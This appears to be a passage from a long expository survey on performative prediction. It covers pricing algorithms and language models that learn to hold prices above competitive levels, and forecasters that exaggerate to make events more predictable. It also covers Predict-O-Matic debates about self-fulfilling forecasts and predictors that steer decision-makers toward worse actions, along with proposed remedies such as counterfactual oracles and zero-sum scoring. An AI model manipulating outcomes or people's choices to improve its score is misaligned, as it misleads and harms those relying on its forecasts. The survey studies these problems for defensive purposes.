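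The programs learned to charge more than the competitive level, though usually less than a monopolist would. The competitive level here is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, in which each program chooses its best price while treating the rival's price as fixed. The programs had learned to take advantage of the effect of today's price on the rival's price tomorrow. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. A price cut therefore brought a quick gain followed by a loss. The programs had no explicit model of each other, but their estimates of long-run earnings included the loss.

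If the high prices depend on this later loss, programs that care less about future profits should charge less, and Calvano and colleagues found that they do. Prices were also lower with three or four firms, though still above the competitive level.

The details of the learning rule strongly affect the prices that pricing programs reach. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared two kinds of programs. One learned only from the price it had actually charged, and its prices often ended up well above the competitive level. The other also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's current price, and its prices ended up close to the competitive level. The second program used more information, but its calculation held the rival's price fixed, so it included the extra sales from a lower price but not the rival's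 response.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models setting prices for competing firms also settled above the competitive level, and they did so quickly and without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The models kept prices high partly to avoid starting price wars. A language model can thus take rivals' reactions into account from its first decision, while a Q-learning program has to discover them through long trial and error.

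These experiments involved only a few firms, which could see each other's prices. A threat to respond to a price cut works only if the other firms notice the cut. Green proved in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* that in a market with many firms, individual firms aren't visible enough to sustain an arrangement based on such threats, unless firms have extraordinarily precise information. So even firms that would like to influence their rivals may have to behave as price-takers in a large market.

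### Performative power

Firms that make predictions also differ in how much they can influence what they predict. A video platform, for example, trains a model to predict what its viewers will watch. The platform can make these predictions more accurate by learning more about viewers' tastes or by steering viewers toward more predictable habits.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure a firm's ability to do the second. A firm's performative power, P, is the largest average change in people's behavior that it could cause by using a different model. They compare a firm that trains on existing data, treating people's behavior as fixed, with one that also counts how its model will change that behavior. The first firm's average error exceeds the second's by at most

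4LP

where L is the most that the error can change per unit of change in behavior. If L is 1 and the firm can change behavior by at most 0.01 on average, counting the effect can reduce its error by no more than 0.04. Hardt and colleagues liken a firm with little performative power to a price-taker, and *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, draws the same parallel between a firm with positive power and a "price maker".

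As in Cournot's model, each firm has less effect as more firms divide the market. Suppose each person picks one of several identical firms at random. As the number of firms grows, their models approach one that has the lowest error on the behavior it produces, when that behavior is treated as fixed. If the firms colluded, they would regain a monopolist's power and choose the model that takes full advantage of steering.

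Competition between two firms can be enough to remove their power over people's behavior entirely. Hardt and colleagues describe a market in which firms decide whom to accept for a service, and people adjust how they present themselves to qualify. If people always choose the firm with the better offer, and neither firm will use a rule that loses money, competition drives both to the most lenient rule they can afford. Neither can then make people change any further. This resembles Bertrand competition, in which two firms selling identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost. A firm's influence therefore depends on how easily its customers can leave, as well as on how many competitors it has. It is greatest for a monopolist that can tailor its decisions to each person.

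An outsider can estimate performative power without knowing the firm's goals. For instance, if swapping the top two items on a page changes what viewers choose, the size of the change gives a lower bound on the platform's power. This bound assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another chooses.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the market price serves as a forecast. If the forecast affects the event, a trader might report a false probability to make the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), proved a limit on how inaccurate the trader's report would be.

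In their simplified market, each trader n reports a probability p_n. The market forecast is the average of these reports, weighted by w_n, which represents trader n's share of the money in the market. The event's actual probability is q = f(market forecast). Each trader's score comes from a proper scoring rule, which makes honest reports best when traders can't affect the outcome. All the traders are full optimizers who know f and account for their own effect on the event.

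The theorem states that in equilibrium, the gap between a trader's report and the actual probability is at most w_n times a factor that depends on the scoring rule and on how strongly the event responds to the forecast. With a yes-or-no event and a score based on squared error, the gap for any report strictly between 0 and 1 is exactly

p_n − q = w_n · s · (p_n − 1/2)

where s is the slope of f. The trader exaggerates, because an event that is closer to certain is easier to predict.

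Suppose f(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p, so a forecast of 80% would make the actual probability 80%. With ten equal traders, each reports 83.3% and the actual probability is 81.7%. With a hundred, each reports 80.3% and the actual probability is 80.2%. The traders become more honest as their weight shrinks, although each still optimizes through every channel. As with the 99 firms, an observer who saw only the reports could not tell whether the traders were partial agents or full agents with little influence.

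A market with one large trader can still give a bad forecast. Suppose one trader has half the weight and a crowd of tiny traders has the rest. The large trader reports 98% and the tiny traders report the actual probability, 86%, so the market forecast is 92%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that people might then prefer to rely on the tiny traders' reports. But if everyone did, those reports would start to influence the event, and the model would no longer describe the market.

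## Predictors that influence what they predict

Each trader in the prediction market above controls only part of the forecast, but a central bank that publishes an inflation forecast controls all of it, as does an AI system that gives the same answer to millions of people. Like the video platform, these forecasters can improve their scores by making the event easier to predict.

### Proper scoring rules

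A scoring rule turns a reported probability and an outcome into a score. Let S(p, q) be the average score for reporting p when the event's actual probability is q. The rule is proper if, for every p and q,

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q)

so that no report does better than the actual probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

The quadratic score is strictly proper. It gives the forecaster twice the probability they assigned to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities they assigned. A forecaster who reports 0.7 for a yes-or-no event gets 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it happens and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it doesn't. On average, this works out to

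S(p, q) = q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The first two terms measure how predictable the event is. They add up to 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a certainty. The last term is a penalty for misreporting. A forecaster who can't affect q can change only the penalty, so they minimize it by reporting q.

### When the report changes the probability

Suppose a respected analyst forecasts whether a startup will raise money, and investors prefer startups that others expect to succeed. If the analyst reports a probability of p, the actual probability is f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. The only report that matches the actual probability is 0.6.

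| Report | Actual probability | Predictability | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.539 | 0.007 | 0.532 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.565 | 0.029 | 0.536 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.597 | 0.065 | 0.532 |

An analyst who takes into account how the report affects the event will report 80%, even though they know this makes the actual probability 68%. The exaggeration worsens their expected score by 0.029, but it also makes the event more predictable, which improves the score by 0.045.

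The slope of the score has the same two parts as the firm's profit:

4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2) · f′(p)

The first part is the gain from a more accurate report with the probability held fixed, and the second is the gain from moving the probability. At a report of 0.8 they are −0.48 and +0.48, so they cancel. An analyst who counts only the first part keeps adjusting the report until it reaches 0.6.

### Optimal and stable reports

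Juan Perdomo and colleagues named these two solutions in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, which started this line of research. (The 2023 review mentioned earlier has the same main title.) A report p is performatively optimal if it maximizes S(p, f(p)), where the probability changes with the report. A report p* is performatively stable if p = p* maximizes S(p, f(p*)), where the probability stays fixed at f(p*). In the example, 0.8 is optimal and 0.6 is stable.

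Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under a strictly proper score, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points of f. If f(p*) = p*, then p* is stable, because under a proper score no report beats p* when the probability is p*. Conversely, if p* is stable, then it is a best report when the probability is f(p*). Under a strictly proper score, the only best report is the actual probability, so p* = f(p*).

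A forecaster can reach the stable report just by updating on new data. If the analyst starts by reporting 0.9 for startups of this kind, 72% of them raise money. Treating that figure as fixed, the analyst changes the report to 0.72. Then 64.8% raise money, so the next report is 0.648, then 0.619, and the reports keep falling toward 0.6. An analyst who started at 0.8 would also end up at 0.6, and would score lower there than at 0.8.

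Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the error measure is smooth and curved enough and the model affects the data weakly enough. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, an event is certain if its reported probability is below 1/2 and impossible otherwise. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable report exists. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes retraining as the foundational way to reach stability and lists several refinements, including one that slows retraining to prevent large jumps.

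### How far the best report is from the truth

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al.) shows that a better scoring rule can rarely make the honest report optimal. At a fixed point, the first part of the slope is zero, so the report can be optimal only if the second part is zero too. With the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, this requires either that the fixed point is exactly 1/2 or that f is flat at the fixed point. For every smooth, strictly proper score, if we pick f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an honest report strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal is zero.

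They also prove limits on the error. Under the quadratic score, the gap between a report p on a yes-or-no question and the actual probability is at most L · |p − 1/2|, where L is the steepest slope of f. If L is less than 1, the distance from the report to the fixed point is at most this limit divided by 1 − L. For the analyst, the limits are 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, which equal the actual gaps.

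For yes-or-no events, a designer can make the gap as small as they like. Let G(p) be S(p, p), the score for an honest report of p. The gap is at most L · |G′(p)|/G″(p), so the designer needs a G whose slope is small compared with its curvature. If G′(p) = e^(40p), the ratio is 1/40 everywhere. The analyst's best report then falls from 0.8 to 0.617, and the actual probability is 0.607.

But under this rule, a small error lowers the score almost 800 times as much when the actual probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with such a tight guarantee penalizes errors unevenly, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the guarantee gets tighter. An AI system trained this way might predict much less accurately near 1/2, where errors hardly affect its score.

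Even this repair fails when there are three outcomes. For any given strength of influence, every proper scoring rule allows an error of at least a certain size. When the influence is weak, that size is roughly proportional to its strength.

To estimate typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 random cases with five outcomes, where the actual probabilities were a linear function of the reported ones. They stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the distance between the optimal report and the actual probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.100, and in a quarter of them it was at least 0.138. Real forecasting problems may look nothing like these random cases, but the cases weren't chosen to produce errors.

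### Several forecasts that would all come true

Holding outcomes fixed leads to honest reports, but more than one report may be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the prediction, so the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the system starts by reporting 0.55, the actual probability of a bank run is 0.538, and retraining lowers the report to 0.1. If it starts at 0.65, the actual probability is 0.660, and the report rises to 0.9. A difference of 0.1 in the starting report makes a bank run nine times as likely. The system never compares the two results, and both score 0.82 under the quadratic score.

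A full optimizer does compare them. Its best report is that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability 94.6% and earns a score of 0.892. Treutlein and Hudson prefer a system that holds outcomes fixed, because its reports match its beliefs and it doesn't choose among the fixed points to serve a goal. They think it could be safe where the only fixed point is harmless, or where most of the fixed points are. They would still prefer a system that predicts only what it can't influence.

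Social scientists worried about forecasts changing what they predict long before machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, since publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can allow for its own effect and still be accurate. For a yes-or-no event whose probability f(p) depends continuously on the published forecast p, the curve q = f(p) starts at or above the line q = p and ends at or below it, so the two must meet, and the forecast is accurate where they do.

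Those proofs didn't explain how to find such a forecast. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can always find one efficiently, even if outcomes jump in response to the forecast, provided that the forecaster may randomize. For example, if an event is certain for reports below 1/2 and impossible otherwise, a forecaster who reports 0.49 half the time and 0.51 half the time is right on average, since the event happens half the time. Only a test that distinguishes sharply between 0.49 and 0.51 would reveal that each report is wrong.

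A forecast can pass all such tests and still be nearly useless. Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining leads to a report of 0.5, which is honest and scores 0.5. Every other report scores higher, up to 0.6 for reports of 0 and 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar case in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model that scores worst when its effect on outcomes is counted. Perdomo proves that a forecast that passes every bounded test can be the worst in this sense and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

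Whether this is a defect depends on what the forecast is for. Perdomo points out that a forecaster could predict better by steering events and treats the accuracy lost by not steering as a limitation of older standards. Oesterheld and colleagues treat the incentive to steer as the problem. A forecaster who reports 0.5 here tells people little but also doesn't push the event toward 0 or 1 to look better informed.

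### Predict-O-Matic

Demski explored these problems in a 2019 short story about Predict-O-Matic, a forecasting system whose makers want only accuracy. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a later post, sorts the story's problems into several kinds. If the system forecasts that stocks will rise, they rise. Its accuracy also improves when the world becomes more regular, so permanent oppression would be a "nice reliable outcome". In a prediction market, the incentive can instead favor unlikely events, because a trader can profit by betting on one and then causing it. Finally, part of the system might start to reason strategically, and training might keep that part because its predictions are useful.

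The post also collects real cases, some of them speculative. In 2017 someone published an apparently fake poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead in Michigan's race for the US Senate. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a share in the sitting senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. A political scientist who followed the case thought the pollsters mainly wanted to fool the press, so it is weak evidence about forecasters' incentives, but it does show how easily a forecast can influence people.

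John Maxwell (2019) argues in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that an ordinary predictor would not look for self-fulfilling forecasts. Its model of the world may include a machine called Predict-O-Matic, but nothing in the model identifies that machine as the predictor itself. It also can't use a forecast as data before it has finished computing it. Maxwell contrasts this with a stock analyst who thinks a share is overvalued, realizes that publishing this view would lower the price, and looks for a column that would still be true after publication. A predictor would do that kind of search only if someone built it in as an extra step.

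Maxwell offered a prize for a good account of what could go wrong, and the people who replied disputed different parts of the argument. Hubinger doubted that the system would lack a self-model, a point he and Maxwell didn't settle. If the system's data contain enough information about itself, it has to represent how it predicts in two places, the machinery that makes the predictions and its picture of the world. Training favors simpler models, so Hubinger expected the two representations to merge. Maxwell replied that people have brains but aren't born knowing how they work, and that a system could reuse its machinery without recognizing itself.

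Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, said that Maxwell's argument holds if the training data covers only past events, because the system's forecasts can't change the answers. But if the system forecasts future events and learns from what happens next, versions that produce self-fulfilling forecasts make smaller errors, and training may select them. Maxwell said this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design in the post.

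Treutlein and Hudson's analysis shows that both could be right, depending on the learning method. If the program adjusts each forecast toward the outcome that followed, it treats the outcome as fixed and moves toward a stable report. If it tries different forecasts and tracks the average score for each, it moves toward the performatively optimal report. In the startup example, a program using the second method would learn to report 0.8, which isn't self-fulfilling.

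A system with no self-model and no search can also drift into self-fulfilling forecasts. In an example by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, a system predicts A or B on each round, choosing each as often as it believes that outcome occurs. A happens 99% of the time when the system predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. If it predicts A half the time, A happens on 49.5% of rounds, so its estimate of how often A occurs falls slightly. The estimate keeps falling until the system almost always predicts B.

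Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, who imagined a system that models itself crudely, as a box that picks whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. A user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. This depends on how well the user protects them, which depends on the box's answer. The system calculates that a low answer would lead the user to neglect the records, keep more on paper and need more paperclips, so it predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. That probability is then the correct answer, so the system reports it, and the crude model becomes accurate because the system relies on it.

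Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, described other ways a predictor could reach a fixed point. For example, users might repeatedly ask the same question, with the system taking its previous answer into account each time. This is the same process that took the analyst from 0.9 toward 0.6. Two systems that know nothing about themselves could also reach a fixed point together if each learns what the other has predicted. So although Maxwell's original argument gives a reason to expect that a predictor won't search for fixed points, the predictor may still reach one.

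### Predicting a world without the prediction

One remedy is to ask about a situation in which the forecast has no effect. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle does this with occasional rounds in which nobody reads the forecast. (An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions.) A random device decides whether to hide the answer, and the oracle gets a score only if it does. Let e be the chance of hiding the answer and q_0 the probability of the event when nobody reads it. The oracle's expected score is then

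e · S(p, q_0)

which is highest at p = q_0. The function f has dropped out, so even a full optimizer has nothing to gain by influencing readers. This assumes that the oracle cares only about the current question. Otherwise it could use the answers that people do read to make later questions easier.

The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody has seen it. Suppose the startup would have a 50% chance of raising money without any forecast. The oracle reports 50%, but if investors read this, the chance becomes 56%. The gap can be much larger when people act on a warning. In 2014 one projection put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the disease. It helped prompt an international response, and the actual number was far lower. The projection was useful, but because people did do more, nobody could check its accuracy against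 the actual number.

Maxwell suggested a similar remedy in the follow-up. Users would ask the predictor what will happen if they ignore its answer, and perhaps also ignore every other highly accurate predictor. If they don't like the answer, they can ask what would happen if they took a particular action.

### Making predictors compete

A predictor that answers questions about particular actions has a new kind of influence, since it can affect which action people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) discusses an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under the first action and a 25% chance under the second. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred under the chosen action.

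If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the predictor's average score is −0.69. If the predictor instead claims that the first action has only a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker takes the second, and the average score rises to −0.56. The predictor scores higher by steering the decision-maker to a worse action because that action's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single predictor can prevent this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

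Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and subtract from each predictor's score the average score of the others. For each action, the decision-maker uses the most favorable prediction. With two predictors, A and B, the results are as follows.

| A's chance for the first action | B's chance for the first action | Action taken | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
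| 50% | 50% | First | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | First | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 20% | 20% | Second | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors lie, either can gain 0.22 by telling the truth. Making the outcome more predictable doesn't help a predictor, because it raises the other's score by the same amount. The predictors can be full optimizers and still behave as if the choice of action were fixed.

Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the predictors are honest about it. The predictors may be wrong about actions the decision-maker doesn't take, though a rival could exploit very large errors. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules have this property. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

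Hudson also trained small models in a simulated task with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training gradient included each prediction's effect on the decision. Models trained with an ordinary score became accurate about the chosen action by influencing the choice toward actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy across all the actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy across all the actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

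In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. One group continued training with a stop-gradient on the choice of action. In a second group, each model competed against an identical copy of itself. This group did about as well as the first because the two methods produce nearly the same gradients. Training for a third group compared two slightly different predictions from the same model. These models unlearned the steering faster and ended up more accurate, perhaps because their training covered a wider range of actions.

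The proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information and that the list of actions is detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to go to but not what to order. A predictor could forecast that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which leads the professor to order something cheap and makes the forecast come true. Adding the dishes to the list removes this influence, and Hudson shows that the professor can search even a very long list with only a few comparisons.

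## Forming beliefs without regard to what believing them causes

The forecasters in the last section changed events by publishing their forecasts. A private belief can also change the facts, as when a speaker does badly because they expect to. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational believer should take such effects into account.

### Direction of fit

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose "butter" is on both the man's list and the detective's record, but the man has put margarine in his basket. The man has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the list wouldn't fix it. The detective has made a mistake in the record and should correct it.

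Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A desire is like the list because we try to change the world to match it, while a belief is like the detective's record because we change it to match the world.

Konek and Levinstein (2017) argue in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that an action is good to the extent that it makes the world match the agent's desires, while a belief is good to the extent that it is accurate. A belief gets no extra credit for making itself accurate. If God believes that there is light before there is any, the belief has no value as a belief at that moment, even if it then causes the light.

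This gives a standard for beliefs, but it doesn't explain how accuracy can be a goal. People normally pursue a goal by any route that works. If a detective wanted only an accurate record, and the record wrongly listed butter, he could slip some butter into the basket.

### Promotion, Leap and Imps

Some philosophers treat accuracy quite literally as a goal. They describe a person's beliefs by credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1, and try to show that rules such as the laws of probability are good ways to keep credences close to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* surveys these arguments. The early ones considered only cases in which credences don't affect the facts. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves dropped that restriction and asked what an epistemic decision theory, which chooses credences for their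 expected accuracy, would then recommend. Three of Greaves's cases are:

- **Promotion.** Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who don't expect it. If Alice's credence in her promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.
- **Leap.** Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps. If his credence in success is x, his chance of success is x.
- **Imps.** Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that the first child is there is x, each of the ten will come out with a chance of 1 − x/2.

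We can measure error by the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose Emily is certain that the child she sees is there. She makes no error about that child, but each of the other ten now has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is 1/2, which is off by 1/2 whether or not the child comes out, so her total error is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. If she instead convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten are certain to come out. She can then predict all ten correctly, so her total error is 1, all of it from her false belief about the child in front of her. Greaves called this an epistemic bribe.

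If Emily's other credences match the chances, her expected error at any x is

(1 − x)² + 10 · (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

The slope has two parts:

−2(1 − x) + 5(1 − x)

The first part, from the child Emily can see, favors raising x, while the second, from the children in the summerhouse, favors lowering it. The second part is larger at every x below 1, so the total error is lowest at x = 0. If Emily counted only the first part, she would raise x to 1. With four children in the summerhouse the two parts would cancel, so the bribe is worthwhile only if there are at least five.

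### Evidential, causal and deliberational versions

Evidential and causal versions of the theory treat adopting a credence like any other act. In these three cases the credence causally affects the facts, so both recommend a credence of 1/2 in Promotion, a credence of 0 or 1 in Leap, and taking the bribe in Imps.

The evidential and causal versions disagree when a credence is evidence about a fact but doesn't affect it. Suppose a gene inclines people to think that they have it, so that someone with a credence of x in having the gene has it with probability 0.1 + 0.8x. The evidential version recommends a credence of 0 or 1, because people who are sure either way are right 90% of the time. But becoming sure doesn't change anyone's genes, so the causal version recommends whatever probability the agent already gave to having the gene.

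In a deliberational version, the agent also treats its leaning toward a credence as evidence, and reconsiders until its credence stops changing. Someone who starts at 0.9 realizes that 82% of people with that credence have the gene, moves to 0.82, and keeps revising in the same way down to 1/2.

Greaves found that a variant of the causal theory handles most of the cases well. Imps is the exception. Joyce and Weatherson (2019) note in *Accuracy and the Imps* that it is a problem for every version Greaves discusses. Emily has conclusive evidence that there is a child in front of her, and many people think she would be irrational to deny it, however much accuracy she gained by doing so.

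### What the usual arguments calculate

The usual arguments for the laws of probability don't recommend the bribe, because they calculate something else. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, sets out the difference. Let c be the agent's current credences, let b be the credences under evaluation, and let U(b, w) be the accuracy of b if w is the way the world is. An evidential agent would evaluate b by

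Σ_w c(w | the agent adopts b) · U(b, w)

The usual arguments instead use

Σ_w c(w) · U(b, w)

The second formula measures how well b fits the world as the agent currently expects it to be, leaving out how adopting b might change the world. Similarly, a stop-gradient lets a program adjust its prediction while holding the target fixed.

Carr thinks the second formula gives more sensible results. In Carr's version of Leap, a yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it. The first formula requires you to be certain that you can or certain that you can't, while the second permits a credence of 1/2 if that was your credence before you considered changing it.

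Carr gives three reasons for permitting you to be unsure. You might have good evidence, such as past experience, that you tend to stay unsure in these situations. What the teacher told you is also symmetrical between success and failure, so a symmetrical credence seems reasonable. And it would be strange for the same evidence to support complete confidence and complete disbelief but nothing in between.

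But if you follow the second formula and stay at 1/2, you know that certainty would have been more accurate, so we can't defend your credence by saying you were aiming at accuracy. Carr concludes that philosophers must either keep the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy and give up some familiar rules, including the laws of probability, or keep the rules and find another justification for them. Carr prefers to keep the rules, but warns that without a justification the second formula is "just so much uninterpreted formalism".

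Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also argue that philosophers have confused two projects. Philosophers in the field usually assume that anyone with coherent credences should expect them to be the most accurate available. Blackwell and Drucker reject this as a principle of epistemic decision theory as they understand it. It can fail in the handstand case, where someone who is 50% confident can expect to become more accurate by becoming certain.

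Measuring credences by their distance from the objective chance rather than from the truth would make every credence in the handstand case equally good. But Carr describes another case in which the chance ends up 0.5 away from your credence unless your credence is 0.79, in which case the chance is also 0.79. By this measure, 0.79 is the best credence, although nothing in your evidence seems to support it.

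### Judging the state instead of the act

Konek and Levinstein interpret the second formula by distinguishing the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. They agree that taking the bribe is the best thing Emily can do if she cares only about accuracy, but they argue that epistemic rationality concerns only the state. On their view, a person's credences are irrational if the person prefers other credences, or should prefer them given the evidence.

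If Emily takes the bribe, she can know that all eleven children will be outside. A credence of 1 in each would fit those facts perfectly, so she should prefer it to her current credences. But she can't gain by switching, because each of the ten children would then have only a 1/2 chance of coming out. The price-taking firm made the same comparison when it was selling 2 units and calculated that it would earn more by selling 4.

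| Case | Credences with the lowest expected error | Rational states, according to Konek and Levinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Imps | 0 for the visible child, 1 for the others | 1 for the visible child, 1/2 for the others |

A credence passes the test if it still looks best to someone who has it, so the rational states are fixed points and the test resembles ratifiability. The test doesn't provide a way to reach such a state. If Alice starts at 0.9, her chance of promotion is 0.1, so she prefers a credence of 0.1. If she moves there, her chance becomes 0.9, so she prefers 0.9 again. The test also selects 0.79 in Carr's example, so anyone who finds that number arbitrary has the same complaint against Konek and Levinstein.

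Their main argument is that adopting a credence for its effects is an action like any other. Building a particle collider or reading your sister's diary might also make your beliefs more accurate, but you aren't epistemically irrational if you do neither. They compare aiming at accuracy with buying a birthday present. You could guarantee that your partner wants the present by buying socks and slipping your partner a pill that makes them want socks. A better strategy is to pay attention to what your partner wants, even if the present matches their wishes less often.

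The weak point is how Emily is supposed to judge her own state. If she has taken the bribe, she is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the other ten will come out. By those credences, she expects no error. Konek and Levinstein reach their verdict by requiring her to use the chances she knows from her evidence, rather than her credences, when the two conflict. They admit that this principle isn't fully general, because someone could offer a bribe for false beliefs about the chances themselves.

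### Trading accuracy between beliefs

Emily's bribe also involves a trade, since she gives up accuracy about one child to gain accuracy about ten others. Berker (2013) argues in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* that theories which base what we ought to believe on the value of true belief permit implausible trades of this kind. On Berker's view, whether a belief leads to true beliefs about other matters is irrelevant to whether that belief is justified.

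Joyce and Weatherson think this rules out too much. They describe a forecaster who has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. Whatever the weather, the squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Moving both credences to 0.5 would reduce the total to 0.5 but make one of the two credences less accurate. If such trades were always wrong, the forecaster could reject this argument for obeying the laws of probability, which Joyce and Weatherson think the forecaster should accept.

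However, the forecaster's trade works with the weather held fixed, while Emily's works only by changing what the children do. We can therefore accept the forecaster's trade and reject Emily's, as we would on Konek and Levinstein's view.

Berker also describes a case that doesn't involve trading off one belief against another. A patient has an illness from which 80% of people don't recover, but this patient will recover if they believe they will. Most people don't think the patient is rationally required to believe it. Konek and Levinstein's test doesn't require it either, provided the patient's chance of recovery without that belief is the usual 20%. Credences of 0.2 and 1 would then each match the chance of recovery that the patient would have with that credence.

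Joyce and Weatherson answer Imps differently, arguing that the bribe doesn't make Emily more accurate. Greaves counts Emily's errors about eleven statements, but Emily's credences commit her to views about many others. For example, if she takes the bribe, she must reject "the first child is here if and only if the second comes out", which is now certain to be true. Joyce and Weatherson therefore count her errors over all 2,048 combinations of children who might be outside. The squared errors add up to about 1 if she refuses the bribe and 2 if she takes it. Using a broad class of error measures, they prove a similar result for anyone who would have to become certain of a completely specific falsehood.

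Emily is still open to smaller bribes under this broader measure. If she lowers her credence in the visible child only to 0.4, each of the others has an 80% chance of coming out. Her expected error over the 2,048 combinations is then 0.994, slightly less than the 0.999 she gets by believing her eyes. So if she counts her influence on the children, she should doubt what she plainly sees.

Joyce and Weatherson accept that their argument doesn't rule out every bribe. In one example, someone correctly gives one event a 90% chance and another a 50% chance. If they raise the first credence to 0.91, the second event becomes certain. Their expected squared error about the two events then falls from 0.34 to 0.09. Joyce and Weatherson don't try to settle this case, but suggest that a rational person should have the credences that constitute being accurate now, rather than those that would cause accuracy.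 This suggestion also ignores the effect a credence can have on accuracy by changing the world.

### Beliefs that make themselves false

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that a person who aims at accuracy should sometimes break the laws of probability. He preferred examples about the believer's own credences, such as "I am at most 50% confident in this statement". Carr gives a version without self-reference, in which you manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at most 0.5.

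Your credences in success and failure should add up to 1. If they do, your lowest possible total squared error is 0.5, which you get by giving each a credence of 0.5. You will then succeed, so both credences are off by 0.5. But if you keep a credence of 0.5 in success and lower your credence in failure to 0, you still succeed and your total error is only 0.25. Aiming for accuracy therefore seems to favor credences that don't add up to 1.

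James Joyce replied by distinguishing acts from states, as Konek and Levinstein do. He compared adopting the incoherent credences to taking a pill that makes people choose one box in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists can recommend the pill and still call choosing one box irrational. Similarly, someone could advise you to adopt the incoherent credences and still criticize you for having them.

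On Konek and Levinstein's test, no credence is rational in such a case. They discuss a boss who is certain to promote Alice if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and certain not to otherwise. Whatever she believes, she should prefer to believe something else. They accept this result because practical choices can raise the same problem. Suppose a person can press either of two buttons, and a machine detects which one they prefer. The preferred button pays $50 and the other pays $100, so the person always prefers the worse option. Carr thinks cases like these can't settle the debate, since every answer is unattractive, and relies on the original handstand case instead.

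### Judging beliefs by their consequences

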